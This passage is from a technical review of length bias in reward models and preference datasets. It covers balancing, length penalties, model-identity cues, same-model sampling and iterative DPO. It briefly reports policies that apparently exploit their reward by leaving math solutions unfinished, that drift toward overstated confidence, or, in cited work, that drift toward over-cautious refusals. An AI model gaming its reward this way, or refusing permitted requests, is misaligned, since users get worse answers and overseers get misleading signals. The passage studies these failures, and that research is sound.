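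The weights themselves make this outcome less surprising. Let z be the number of words by which the chosen response is longer, measured in standard deviations from the average. With the values that Wang and colleagues give, the weight of a pair is about

0.97 − 2.47z

for z between −1 and 1, and exactly 1 outside that range. A pair whose chosen response is one standard deviation shorter than average counts 3.4 times. The weight reaches zero at z = 0.39 and falls to −1.5 at z = 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues handle a negative weight by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. If they did so here too, training taught the model that many longer winners had lost.

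This intervention was far stronger than balancing, which never reverses a label. Wang and colleagues chose its strength to match the spread of weights in their own method and ran it only once. They acknowledge that tuning it might give a better compromise. The experiment shows how badly a length correction can overshoot, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a mild one.

Their main method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects the model's loss on the three kinds of comparison, then weights pairs to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. It failed on some requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. When the full answer was longer or more formatted than the refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, averaged over five runs. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training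 pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. Patterning had given these pairs low or negative weights. After they reset the weights to 1, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the overall gain on Hard comparisons remained.

When the preferred response answers a request and the rejected one refuses it, the preferred response tends to be longer because an answer takes more words than a refusal. A developer who balances by length alone would discard many of these pairs along with those in which a response was preferred for its padding. It would be safer to first identify groups of pairs in which the better response needs more words, and exempt them from balancing.

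Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a milder form of balancing for reward models that help them select training data. If the chosen response is longer in a share f of the pairs and shorter in the rest, they sample longer winners with a share of

σ((2f − 1) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function and τ sets the strength. With f = 60% and τ = 1, longer winners make up 55% of the sample, halfway to balance. A larger τ brings the share closer to 50%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also subtract an amount proportional to the length difference, both in the training loss and in the final score. A network that can represent length could cancel this penalty by raising its own score by the same amount per token, so the subtraction helps only to the extent that training doesn't reach that solution.

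### Recent reward models that penalize length

Some recent reward models seem to have been overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* describes a test of five reward models on grade-school mathematics. The researchers collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one.

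| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution expanded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it strongly favored correct solutions when they were longer. The four newer models did the opposite, and the one from the Allen Institute lost 25 points when the correct solution was expanded. A rater might reasonably prefer a concise solution, but not if it is wrong and the longer one is correct.

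A second experiment makes it unlikely that the lower scores are fully justified by mistakes introduced during expansion. The researchers found the direction in each model's internal state that separates expanded solutions from normal ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This left any mistakes in the text unchanged. Accuracy on expanded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute model and by 8 to 10 points for the two Qwen models, while accuracy at normal length barely changed. For Skywork's Llama model, the gain was only 2 points and not statistically significant.

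The researchers link the penalty to the training data, which the developers had curated to remove a preference for long responses. That is plausible, but they didn't train the same models on uncurated data for comparison. The newer models also don't penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, the scores from Skywork's Llama model still correlated with length at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This correlation covers many kinds of prompts, and the longer responses may also contain more content. A reward model can therefore favor longer responses overall but still give a solution a lower score for explaining every step.

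### What the extra words contain

Correcting for length may remove bias or useful information, depending on what the extra words add. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide response quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the response one could not predict from the prompt). They assume that a rater's view of quality rises with the sum of the two.

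To test this, they varied one part while trying to hold the other constant. GPT-4 wrote responses under different instructions, then judged them against its ordinary responses. Pasting the same response three times tripled its length without adding information, and these responses won less than half the time. Responses that rambled through unrelated details also lost to ordinary ones, although their information mass was similar. When the instructions asked only for more or less detail, detailed responses beat ordinary ones and concise responses lost to them. As a judge, GPT-4 evidently did not favor responses just for being longer.

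A weakness of the division is that conditional entropy doesn't distinguish a useful fact from an irrelevant one, so only desirability can lower the score of the rambling response. Even so, the experiments separate cases that balancing treats alike. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, balancing puts the pair in the same bin whether the extra tokens add a missing step or repeat the introduction.

More information can also make a response worse. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's labels for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the best response. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and reinforcement learning against it didn't lengthen outputs.

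Reward models may score longer responses higher because those responses are better. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed responses with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed responses the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, which Hu and colleagues interpret as length bias. But human raters also preferred the detailed responses to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, and the concise responses to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, so the reward models' ranking may have been right. The repeated responses would be a better test because they are longer but contain nothing new.

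Human raters also compared the detailed and concise responses with new GPT-4 responses of similar length, grouped into bands 200 words wide. The detailed responses won 56.0% of the time, down from 61.6% without length matching, and the concise ones won 29.6%, up from 10.8%. Matching lengths this way removed about half of the detailed responses' advantage and of the concise responses' disadvantage. Length could still explain some of the remaining difference, because a 60-word response and a 190-word one fall into the same band.

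## What remains when lengths are equal

Length matching is stricter than the 200-word bands in that comparison, because it leaves almost no difference in length within a pair. But if the two responses come from different models, their style can still show which model wrote each one, as formatting did in the fixed pairs described earlier. A reward model can then learn to give higher scores to responses from the model that usually wins, instead of scoring them on their content.

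### Predicting preferences without the content

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, tested how well this shortcut works on EmoPrefer, a dataset for which annotators watched video clips, read two descriptions of the emotions in each, and picked the more accurate one. A judge model has to predict that choice. The larger version of the dataset has 2,096 pairs, with descriptions from seven models and one annotator per pair. The researchers excluded the 471 pairs that annotators had called equal, leaving 1,625. In every pair, the two descriptions came from different models.

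They report a weighted F1 score instead of accuracy. For each position, first or second, F1 combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For each position, precision is the share of the judge's picks that match the annotator's choice, and recall is the share of that position's wins that the judge also picks. The final score averages the two positions' F1 values, weighted by how often each position won, on a scale from 0 to 100. One position won 1,000 times and the other 625, so a coin flip would score about 51. Always picking the position that won more often would score only 47, although it would be right 62% of the time.

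The researchers compared two trained judges with probes, which are simple classifiers that never receive the video or the text. Both judges were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, one limited to text and one that also processes video frames and sound. The length probe uses only the number of characters in each description, the generator probe uses only the names of the models that wrote them, and a combined probe uses both. An even simpler rule picks the description whose model won more often in the training pairs. The table gives scores for all pairs held out from training, then for the held-out pairs whose lengths differ by less than 15%.

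| | All 1,625 pairs | 310 length-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length probe | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Generator probe | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| Combined probe | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Win-rate rule | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Audio-visual judge | 66.8 | 65.3 |

Model names alone predicted the annotators' choices almost as well as either judge did. Matching lengths made the length probe useless but barely changed the win-rate rule's score, though with 310 pairs each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 5 points. The length probe could score 40.0 without having learned anything backwards. When lengths are nearly equal, it has little information except position, and always picking the same position would score 40 if that position won about 56% of the matched pairs.

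The judges never see the models' names, but a classifier that counts words and two-word phrases identified the model from its description 99.5% of the time, against 14.3% for random guessing. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the wordiest model won only 63% of its comparisons, so model identity is not just a proxy for length.

When Yang and colleagues shuffled the model names across pairs and retrained the generator probe, its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, about the same as always picking one position. Swapping only the two model names in each pair reversed 45% of the combined probe's decisions, and swapping only the lengths reversed 32%. Length therefore influenced the combined probe, even though adding it to the names raised the score by just 0.3 points. These tests show what influences the probe's decisions, but they don't explain why annotators chose as they did.

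The matched pairs were a test set, and nobody trained a judge on matched pairs alone, but any reward model trained on them could learn a cue that predicts the winner among them. By the earlier log-odds calculation, a cue that is right in 66% of pairs gets a weight of ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 points, and matching lengths does not reduce that weight.

Matching can also discard most of the training pairs. It would keep 19% of the pairs in this version of EmoPrefer. An earlier version has descriptions from only two models, and there the length probe and the generator probe both scored 79.7. Those two models differ so consistently in length that only one of the 563 usable pairs had matched lengths.

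### Bias or a fair estimate of quality

A preference for certain models may be reasonable. If annotators checked each description against the video, a model's win rate measures how often it describes emotions better than its rivals, so it makes sense to predict that the model with the better record will win. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the annotators themselves were judging style.

In 552 pairs, the annotator chose the description from the model with the lower win rate. These pairs were used to test whether the judges were evaluating the descriptions or just favoring the model with the higher win rate. The text judge chose the description from the model with the higher win rate in 79.7% of these pairs, and the audio-visual judge did so in 73.0%. Random guessing would give 50%.

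Some of this could be annotator error, since only one person labelled each pair. Suppose that the model with the higher win rate writes the better description in 75% of pairs, and that an annotator picks the better description 80% of the time. The rule would then agree with annotators in 65% of pairs, close to the 66% in EmoPrefer. In the pairs where they disagree, the rule would be right 43% of the time, so a perfect judge would side with it that often. With these invented figures, annotator error explains part of the judges' behaviour but leaves much of it unexplained.

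On the matched pairs, only the text judge was right in 38 cases and only the audio-visual judge was right in 37, so access to the video brought no detectable gain. Yet without the video, a judge can tell from the text that a description comes from a model with a good record, but can't check whether it describes this clip accurately.

Yang and colleagues also tried to isolate a content score by adapting Odin, the method that separates quality from length. They trained the score to be uncorrelated with both length and the models' win rates. The text version scored 50.5, no better than chance. This isn't strong evidence that the judges had learned nothing about content, because if some models do describe emotions more accurately, a score that can't correlate with win rates can't reflect that. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove real signs of quality.

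Whether the identity cue does harm depends on how developers use the reward model. The cue can be a fair guide for choosing between responses from different models. But in reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, all the responses come from one policy, and the reward model can use the cue only to favor responses that sound like a successful model's. The policy can then learn that model's phrasing without becoming as accurate. If the successful model tends to write at length, imitating its style could make responses longer again, even though the training pairs had equal lengths.

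Yang and colleagues recommend removing the cue by balancing the winners within each pairing of models, so that each model wins half the time. This would mean dropping about 520 of EmoPrefer's 1,625 pairs. Like length balancing, it selects pairs by their outcome, and it discards evidence that the better model's descriptions are better. Drawing both descriptions from one model would avoid this, but EmoPrefer contains no such pairs.

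### Does the result apply to general reward models?

EmoPrefer is a narrow case. Its texts all have the same purpose, which makes the habits of the seven models easy to tell apart. Emotions are also hard to judge from a clip, so the judges have less evidence besides authorship than a reward model has in mathematics or code, where it can find errors in the text itself. The judges learned from fewer than 2,000 pairs, while general reward models often train on tens of thousands, and in some of those pairs the same model may have written both responses.

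Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, found the same cue in human preferences between AI-generated videos. On one benchmark, the identities of the two generators were enough to predict 74.1% of the labels. They also tested reward models on pairs in which both videos have the same frames, but one has its segments in the wrong order. Human raters picked the original every time, and the best of nine reward models did so in 60.8% of pairs. A reward model can evidently recognise the better generator without being able to notice an obvious fault, since one preferred a strong generator's video to a weaker one's 88.2% of the time but picked the correctly ordered video only 47.7% of the time.

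For text, the evidence is more modest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares how reward models rank the same responses, so that differences in the responses' quality cancel out. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Those trained on Tülu's preference data also favoured Tülu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models also raise or lower scores depending on how closely a response resembles a particular language model's style. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal state reduced length bias but did not work well against this style bias.

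These results make it likely that general reward models use authorship to some extent, but they don't suggest that authorship explains as much of their behaviour as it does in EmoPrefer.

### What a length penalty did to a policy

*Reward Bias Substitution* examines what happens after a developer corrects a reward for length. Its main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork's Llama-based reward model on prompts from UltraFeedback. The training method generates four responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

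reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, for 12 runs in total.

The researchers then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, each policy also had to output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. The table gives averages over the four runs.

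| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the penalty set to λ = 8, responses became 17% shorter than without a penalty, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty must have caused these changes. A separate test of whether the policy abandons its answers when a user challenges them showed no significant change.

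*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a length penalty as moving pressure from length to confidence. Caveats add words, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. *One Bias After Another* found this preference in all five reward models it tested. Each preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the doubt was added to the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

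The experiment gives weaker evidence for this explanation than for the harm itself. The gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence, so the penalty could have damaged factual answers in some other way. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended on stated confidence in these runs, or whether the policy refused more questions. They also cite experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which policies trained with a similar penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals rather than confident answers.

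The harm is also clear only at the stronger setting. With λ = 4, the penalty roughly cancelled the growth in length, so responses were about as long as before training. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy at this setting could have been due to chance. With λ = 8, responses became much shorter than the original model's, and results varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

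### Why a fixed test set can miss the harm

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by measuring its accuracy or the correlation between its scores and length. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such checks can't show that a correction worked. The effect of a correction depends on the model that developers then train, and a fixed test set contains no information about that model.

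The proof uses a simple case. A reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and substance, but only substance is real quality. A developer then deletes the length term. Suppose the three features are normally distributed in the starting model's responses, and training carries the usual penalty β for moving away from that model. Deleting the length term then changes the average of each other feature by

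−(covariance of length and that feature in the starting model's responses) / β.

Rewarding length also increased other features that tended to occur in longer responses, and that increase disappears when the reward for length is removed. The next table shows the results for four starting models.

| In the starting model, longer responses have | Confidence | Substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less substance | Unchanged | Rises | Bias removed |
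| Less substance and less confidence | Rises | Rises | Better answers, but a new bias |
| Slightly more substance and less confidence | Rises | Falls slightly | Bias relocated |
| More substance | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test responses are the same in all four cases. Every score that anyone can compute from the test set is therefore the same too, even if the testers know the true quality of each response. (In the original proof, longer responses are more confident, so confidence falls where the table has it rising. The paper counts a change in either direction as substitution, and reversing the sign doesn't affect the argument.)

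The substance column depends on the within-model association described earlier, which a test set of responses from other models can't reveal.

The proof shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from that model, testers who know β can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to responses with higher rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

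The alternative is to train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare them. Developers need to measure real quality to see whether the answers improved, and other surface features, such as confidence and agreement with the user, to detect any new bias, which can appear even when the answers improve. The comparison can still miss a bias that nobody thought to measure. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveys came with all the necessary measurements.

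Checking with best-of-n selection takes less compute. The researchers tested an existing method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the estimate. When they pooled responses to many general prompts, the method cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-n selection chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading. On grade-school mathematics, the method lowered the accuracy of answers selected by the Allen Institute's reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%, but changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points for the other four models.

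### What this implies for length-matched pairs

*Reward Bias Substitution* penalized length in the reward and did not re-pair any training data, so applying its results to length matching is an inference. The paper predicts that its conclusion about test sets will also hold for changes to the data, but its proof doesn't cover such changes.

Matching will probably do less damage than the penalty did. A penalty lowers the reward with every extra token, which pushes the policy to cut caveats and useful detail. Matched pairs don't add this pressure, so they don't push the policy below its original length, where the clearest harm appeared.

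But matching lengths could affect stated confidence in another way. If two responses both have 200 words and one spends 30 of them on caveats, it has 30 fewer for content. A rater who cares only about content will tend to choose the other response, and the reward model may learn to score caveats lower even though the rater had nothing against them. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could do so directly by training one reward model on a full dataset and another on its length-matched pairs, optimizing the same policy against each, and comparing the length, stated confidence and accuracy of the two policies' responses. A third reward model, trained on a random subset the same size as the matched one, would show how much of any difference came from having fewer pairs.

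## Pairs sampled from one model

Sampling both responses from one model removes cues about which model wrote each response, which matching them by length does not. If the instructions and sampling settings are also the same, both responses reflect the same ability, style and usual length, so they differ only by chance before a rater chooses between them.

Even with an accurate rater, chosen responses can be longer on average than rejected ones, because length and quality are still associated among responses from the same model. Sampling both responses from one model doesn't determine how strong that association is, or whether it is positive or negative.

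### What still varies from sample to sample

A language model randomly samples one token at a time, and an early token can change everything that follows. When asked for a travel plan, it may include a section on costs in one sample and omit it in the next. The sample that covers more is longer and usually better. Another sample may include a digression on the history of the hotel, which makes it longer but worse.

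Incomplete responses can shift the association between length and quality in either direction. The model may end its answer early, which makes the response short, or be cut off at the maximum length, which makes it as long as possible. In mathematics, the final answer comes last, so a response that is cut off is wrong.

Even a modest share of these cut-off samples can create a strong length rule. Suppose 10% of a model's samples reach the limit and are therefore wrong, while 70% of the others are correct regardless of length. If each pair combines a correct and an incorrect sample, the rejected response is cut off in 27% of pairs, and the chosen response is shorter in all of these. In the other pairs, the chosen response is longer half the time. Length-rule accuracy is then 36.5%, so always picking the shorter response would be right 63.5% of the time. This rule is about as strong as the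 one in RLCD, but in the opposite direction, and it comes entirely from a sampling setting. Developers can avoid it by raising the limit or dropping unfinished samples before forming pairs.

### Five answers from GPT-4o

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of difficult questions in fields such as medicine, biology and history. GPT-4o wrote the questions and all the candidate answers, and Skywork's Llama-based reward model scored the answers. For preference training, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

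Yin and colleagues examined response length across 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. Chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of prompts, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. They conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions.

That is fair, but the association is not small. With five candidates, the longest would win 20% of the time if length were irrelevant, and it won about one and a half times as often as that. This figure is also more informative than the correlation, which pools responses to different prompts. Some questions may get both longer answers and higher scores, which would raise the pooled correlation without affecting any pair.

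The 30.8% gives a rough estimate of how accurate a rule that always picks the longer response would be. If length and reward are normally distributed among the answers to a prompt, the longest of five answers has the highest reward 30.8% of the time when the correlation between length and reward is about 0.28. The rule would then match the reward model's choice in about 59% of random pairs and 68% of pairs that combine the best of five with the worst. The 68% is higher than the rule's accuracy on any of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced, even though one model wrote all the answers here.

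A reward model selected the responses, so these numbers reflect both its bias toward length and any real advantage of GPT-4o's longer answers. The questions often have several parts, such as causes, treatments and rare complications, so a longer answer may well cover more of them. Separating the two effects requires a task where something other than a rater determines which response is better.

### When shorter samples are more often correct

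For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can label each response by comparing its final answer with the right one, so a preference for length can't affect the labels. However, a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled correct.

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples per problem from each of two small models that reason at length before answering, DeepScaleR and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both with 1.5 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and the harder MATH set. For each problem, they ranked each model's ten samples from shortest to longest, then computed accuracy at each rank across all problems.

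The table shows the most accurate rank, the share of problems with both correct and incorrect samples (calculated from the researchers' counts), and the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses in tokens.

| Model and problem set | Most accurate rank | Problems with mixed results | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, GSM8K | 4th shortest | 66% | 667 | 842 |
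| DeepSeek distilled, MATH | 2nd shortest | 42% | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 2nd shortest | 32% | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | Shortest | 19% | 2,460 | 6,106 |

Accuracy peaked among the four shortest samples in every case and declined among the longer ones. The two right-hand columns greatly overstate the effect for response pairs. Hard problems lead to longer responses and more mistakes, so the averages mainly compare different problems. Both responses in a pair address the same problem, so only the ranking by length is relevant.

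A token limit complicates the ranking. Su and colleagues stopped every sample at about 8,000 tokens, and incorrect responses to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000. If the incorrect responses that finished averaged 4,000 tokens, about 60% of the distilled model's incorrect MATH responses would have hit the limit. Su and colleagues acknowledge that long samples may fail because they reach the limit or because extra reasoning introduces errors. The longest sample was wrong and the second-longest was correct for about 5% of problems with DeepScaleR and 10% with the distilled model, which fits both explanations. The limit is less likely to explain the results on GSM8K, where responses were much shorter.

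On these tasks, an accurate rater would often choose the shorter of two samples from the same model, the reverse of the pattern in PiKa. But for three of the four combinations, the shortest sample was less accurate than a slightly longer one, so a reward model that fits the data well would score moderately short responses above the shortest ones.

Su and colleagues also tested how easily a model learns a length preference from its own samples. They drew two responses to each problem and always marked the shorter one as chosen, whether or not it was correct. They trained the models with SimPO, a method related to DPO that scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. Most of the reduction came from incorrect responses, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter.

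Both responses in each of these pairs came from one model, so same-model pairing doesn't stop a policy from learning a rule about length. The rule did little damage here because it favored shorter responses, which was useful for these models. It could have done more damage with models whose short samples skip necessary steps.

### Reward models that mark long solutions down

A separate reward model can learn the reversed rule too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports experiments with pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. According to *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), Mixtral-8x7B generated 1.8 million solutions for this dataset, and matching correct with incorrect ones gave 257,584 pairs for 12,518 problems. The solutions all come from one model,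 but a collection this large may mix prompts and sampling settings. If one prompt produced longer and less accurate solutions than another, length and correctness would again be confounded, as they can be when pairs come from different models.

The researchers trained several reward models on these pairs, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then grouped the correct solutions in the test set by length and averaged the scores in each group. The standard reward model and two more elaborate ones gave noticeably lower scores to longer solutions. Since all the solutions were correct, they should arguably have scored about the same.

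This finding is weaker than it looks because the solutions answer different problems. Any part of the score that depends only on the problem has no effect on the loss. A reward model could therefore give low scores to all solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long, and still have no preference for length between two solutions to the same problem. Scoring several correct solutions to each problem would show whether length affects the score when the problem is the same.

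Yang, Yang and colleagues propose a reward model that splits its internal state into two parts and computes the score from only the first. During training, a second scoring layer is trained to predict the preferred response from the second part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. This should move information about quality into the first part and leave irrelevant features in the second. The average score varied less across length groups than it did for a version of Odin trained on the same data, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.12. Accuracy on test pairs was 70.1%, compared with 67.9% for the standard reward model and 68.8% for Odin.

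If brevity were a strong sign of correctness in these pairs, suppressing length should have lowered accuracy somewhat, as balancing did on WebGPT. Accuracy didn't fall, which suggests either that length carried little useful information here or that the other changes to the reward model made up for the loss.

A reversed rule, under which shorter solutions score higher, may harm a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training against the standard reward model raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 80.4% to 85.5% but lowered it on MATH, where solutions tend to be longer, from 53.3% to 50.1%. With InfoRM, a method that limits how much information the score can use, MATH accuracy fell to 24.9%. The policy often gave truncated or incomplete solutions without the required final answer, possibly because it had learned that leaving them unfinished raised its reward.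 Yang, Yang and colleagues cite the reward model's length curve in support of this explanation. But the experiment also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so some solutions may have been cut off because they were too long.

PiKa and the mathematics experiments differ in the model, the task and the method of labelling, so we can't tell which of these reverses the association. Because it can reverse, a developer can't assume its direction. A correction that lowers the score of longer responses might help with GPT-4o's answers to medical questions, but it would strengthen the bias in a reward model that already gives long solutions lower scores.

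### Do responses still grow over rounds of training?

Some developers use online preference learning, which samples new pairs throughout training. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each new prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training on these pairs produces the policy for the next round. Both responses in a pair come from the same version of the policy, which avoids the version problem in Anthropic's and Meta's data.

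In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tracked response lengths over four such rounds with two methods, starting from a version of Mistral 7B. They first trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, then used 5,000 new prompts in each round. Iterative DPO labeled pairs with PairRM, a separate model that compares two responses, while SPA labeled them with the policy's own DPO score.

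| | Average length, characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 901 | 7.6% |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| After four rounds, Iterative DPO | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| After four rounds, SPA | 2,412 | 14.2% |

Responses kept getting longer, by 21% with Iterative DPO and 71% with SPA. AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate also rose, which suggests that the policies improved in other ways. Some of the added length may have been useful content.

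Sampling both responses from one model can't correct a length bias that the judge learned from mixed-model pairs. SPA's labels come from a policy trained on UltraFeedback, whose pairs are mixed-model. If that policy learned to favour length because stronger models wrote longer responses, it will also favour the longer of its own two samples. The next policy is trained on those labels and then labels the pairs for the following round, so the bias can carry over.

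Repeated rounds also weaken the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting model. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by

exp(reward / β),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Kim and colleagues use the policy from each round as the starting model for the next. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the factor after T rounds is

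exp(T × reward / β).

Four rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with β divided by four. If lengths are normally distributed and the reward rises by w per word, each round adds an average of w × (variance of length) / β words. With a standard deviation of 50 words, a reward of 0.1 points per 100 words and β = 0.1, responses grow by an average of 25 words per round. Because each round starts from the previous round's model, they are 100 words longer after four rounds, so even a small length weight can have a substantial effect.

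The actual growth was less regular. Iterative DPO added only 9 characters in the first round and nearly 300 over the next three. Ordinary DPO favors longer responses, which may also have contributed to the growth.

Kim and colleagues tried two direct corrections for length with Iterative DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the judge's scores reduced the final average response length only from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, and adding a length term to the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. Stronger versions of both corrections made first-round responses slightly longer than no correction did. A penalty on the judge's scores can change a pair's label only when the two scores are close relative to the difference in length, so it may leave most pairs unchanged.

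Their own method worked better. It estimates which qualities people preferred in the original pairs, such as depth, clarity or a formal tone, and keeps the mix of these qualities stable from round to round by including them in the policy's instructions. Average length rose only from 1,135 to 1,187 characters, and the length-controlled win rate reached 15.2%. However, the full method samples the two responses under different instructions, so they come from two generators by the definition used here. One response may be sampled with instructions for depth and the other with instructions for something closer to brevity, which can create a small length confound within the pair.

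Kim and colleagues made this change because responses written under the same instructions were too similar to judge well. The win rate was 10.8% with one set of instructions for both responses and 12.3% with a different set for each. Gradually reducing the difference between the two sets over the rounds raised it to 15.2%. Repeated runs of the full method varied by about one point, so the initial gain from using two sets could be partly chance, and using two sets slightly lowered the score on another benchmark.

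### What same-model pairs cost

The same problem affects any rater who makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the two models' average quality differs by 2 points. If a rater's estimate of each response's quality has a random error of 1 point, the rater picks the better response in 87% of pairs with one response from each model, but in only 75% of pairs from the same model. The extra errors don't favour longer or shorter responses, but they give the reward model poorer evidence about quality, so it may rely more on length.

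Developers can widen the quality gap within a pair by drawing more samples and keeping the best and worst, as in PiKa. With five samples, the average gap is about twice that of a random pair. But this also strengthens any tendency for the preferred response to be longer or shorter, as it does when the samples come from several models, so it loses part of the benefit of pairing responses from the same model.

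When a program checks the answers, the drawback is that some problems yield no pairs, because a problem is usable only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, that held for 66% of GSM8K problems with the distilled model, but only 19% of MATH problems with DeepScaleR. As a model improves, more of its samples agree, so developers have to find harder problems or draw more samples for each problem.

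These costs are hard to weigh against the benefits because no available comparison changes only the pairing. Yin and colleagues report that a policy trained on PiKa's data won 41.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 18.4% for one trained with UltraFeedback, but the prompts, generators, raters and earlier training also differed. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, initial training on UltraFeedback's mixed-model pairs lengthened responses by 508 characters, while four rounds of training on same-model pairs added 300 with Iterative DPO and 1,003 with SPA. The number of pairs and the source of the labels also changed between the initial training and the later rounds.

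A cleaner test would collect two responses to every prompt from each of two models. Researchers could pair responses from the same model in one dataset and from different models in another, using the same judge for both. The two datasets would contain the same responses, so if reward models trained on them learned different weights for length, the difference would have to come from the pairing or its effect on the judge's accuracy.

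Sampling every pair from one generator also limits the reward model's training data to that generator's strengths and mistakes. PiKa's pairs come from GPT-4o, while the policy trained on them is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A longer answer may cover more of the question if it comes from GPT-4o but be repetitive if it comes from the smaller model. Developers can avoid this mismatch by sampling from the policy itself, but they then need new labels whenever training changes how it writes.

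## Pairs rebuilt to separate content from length

Sampling both responses from one model leaves their differences to chance. Developers can instead choose the differences by taking responses from other prompts, rewriting a response at a different length, or editing a poor response to improve it.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

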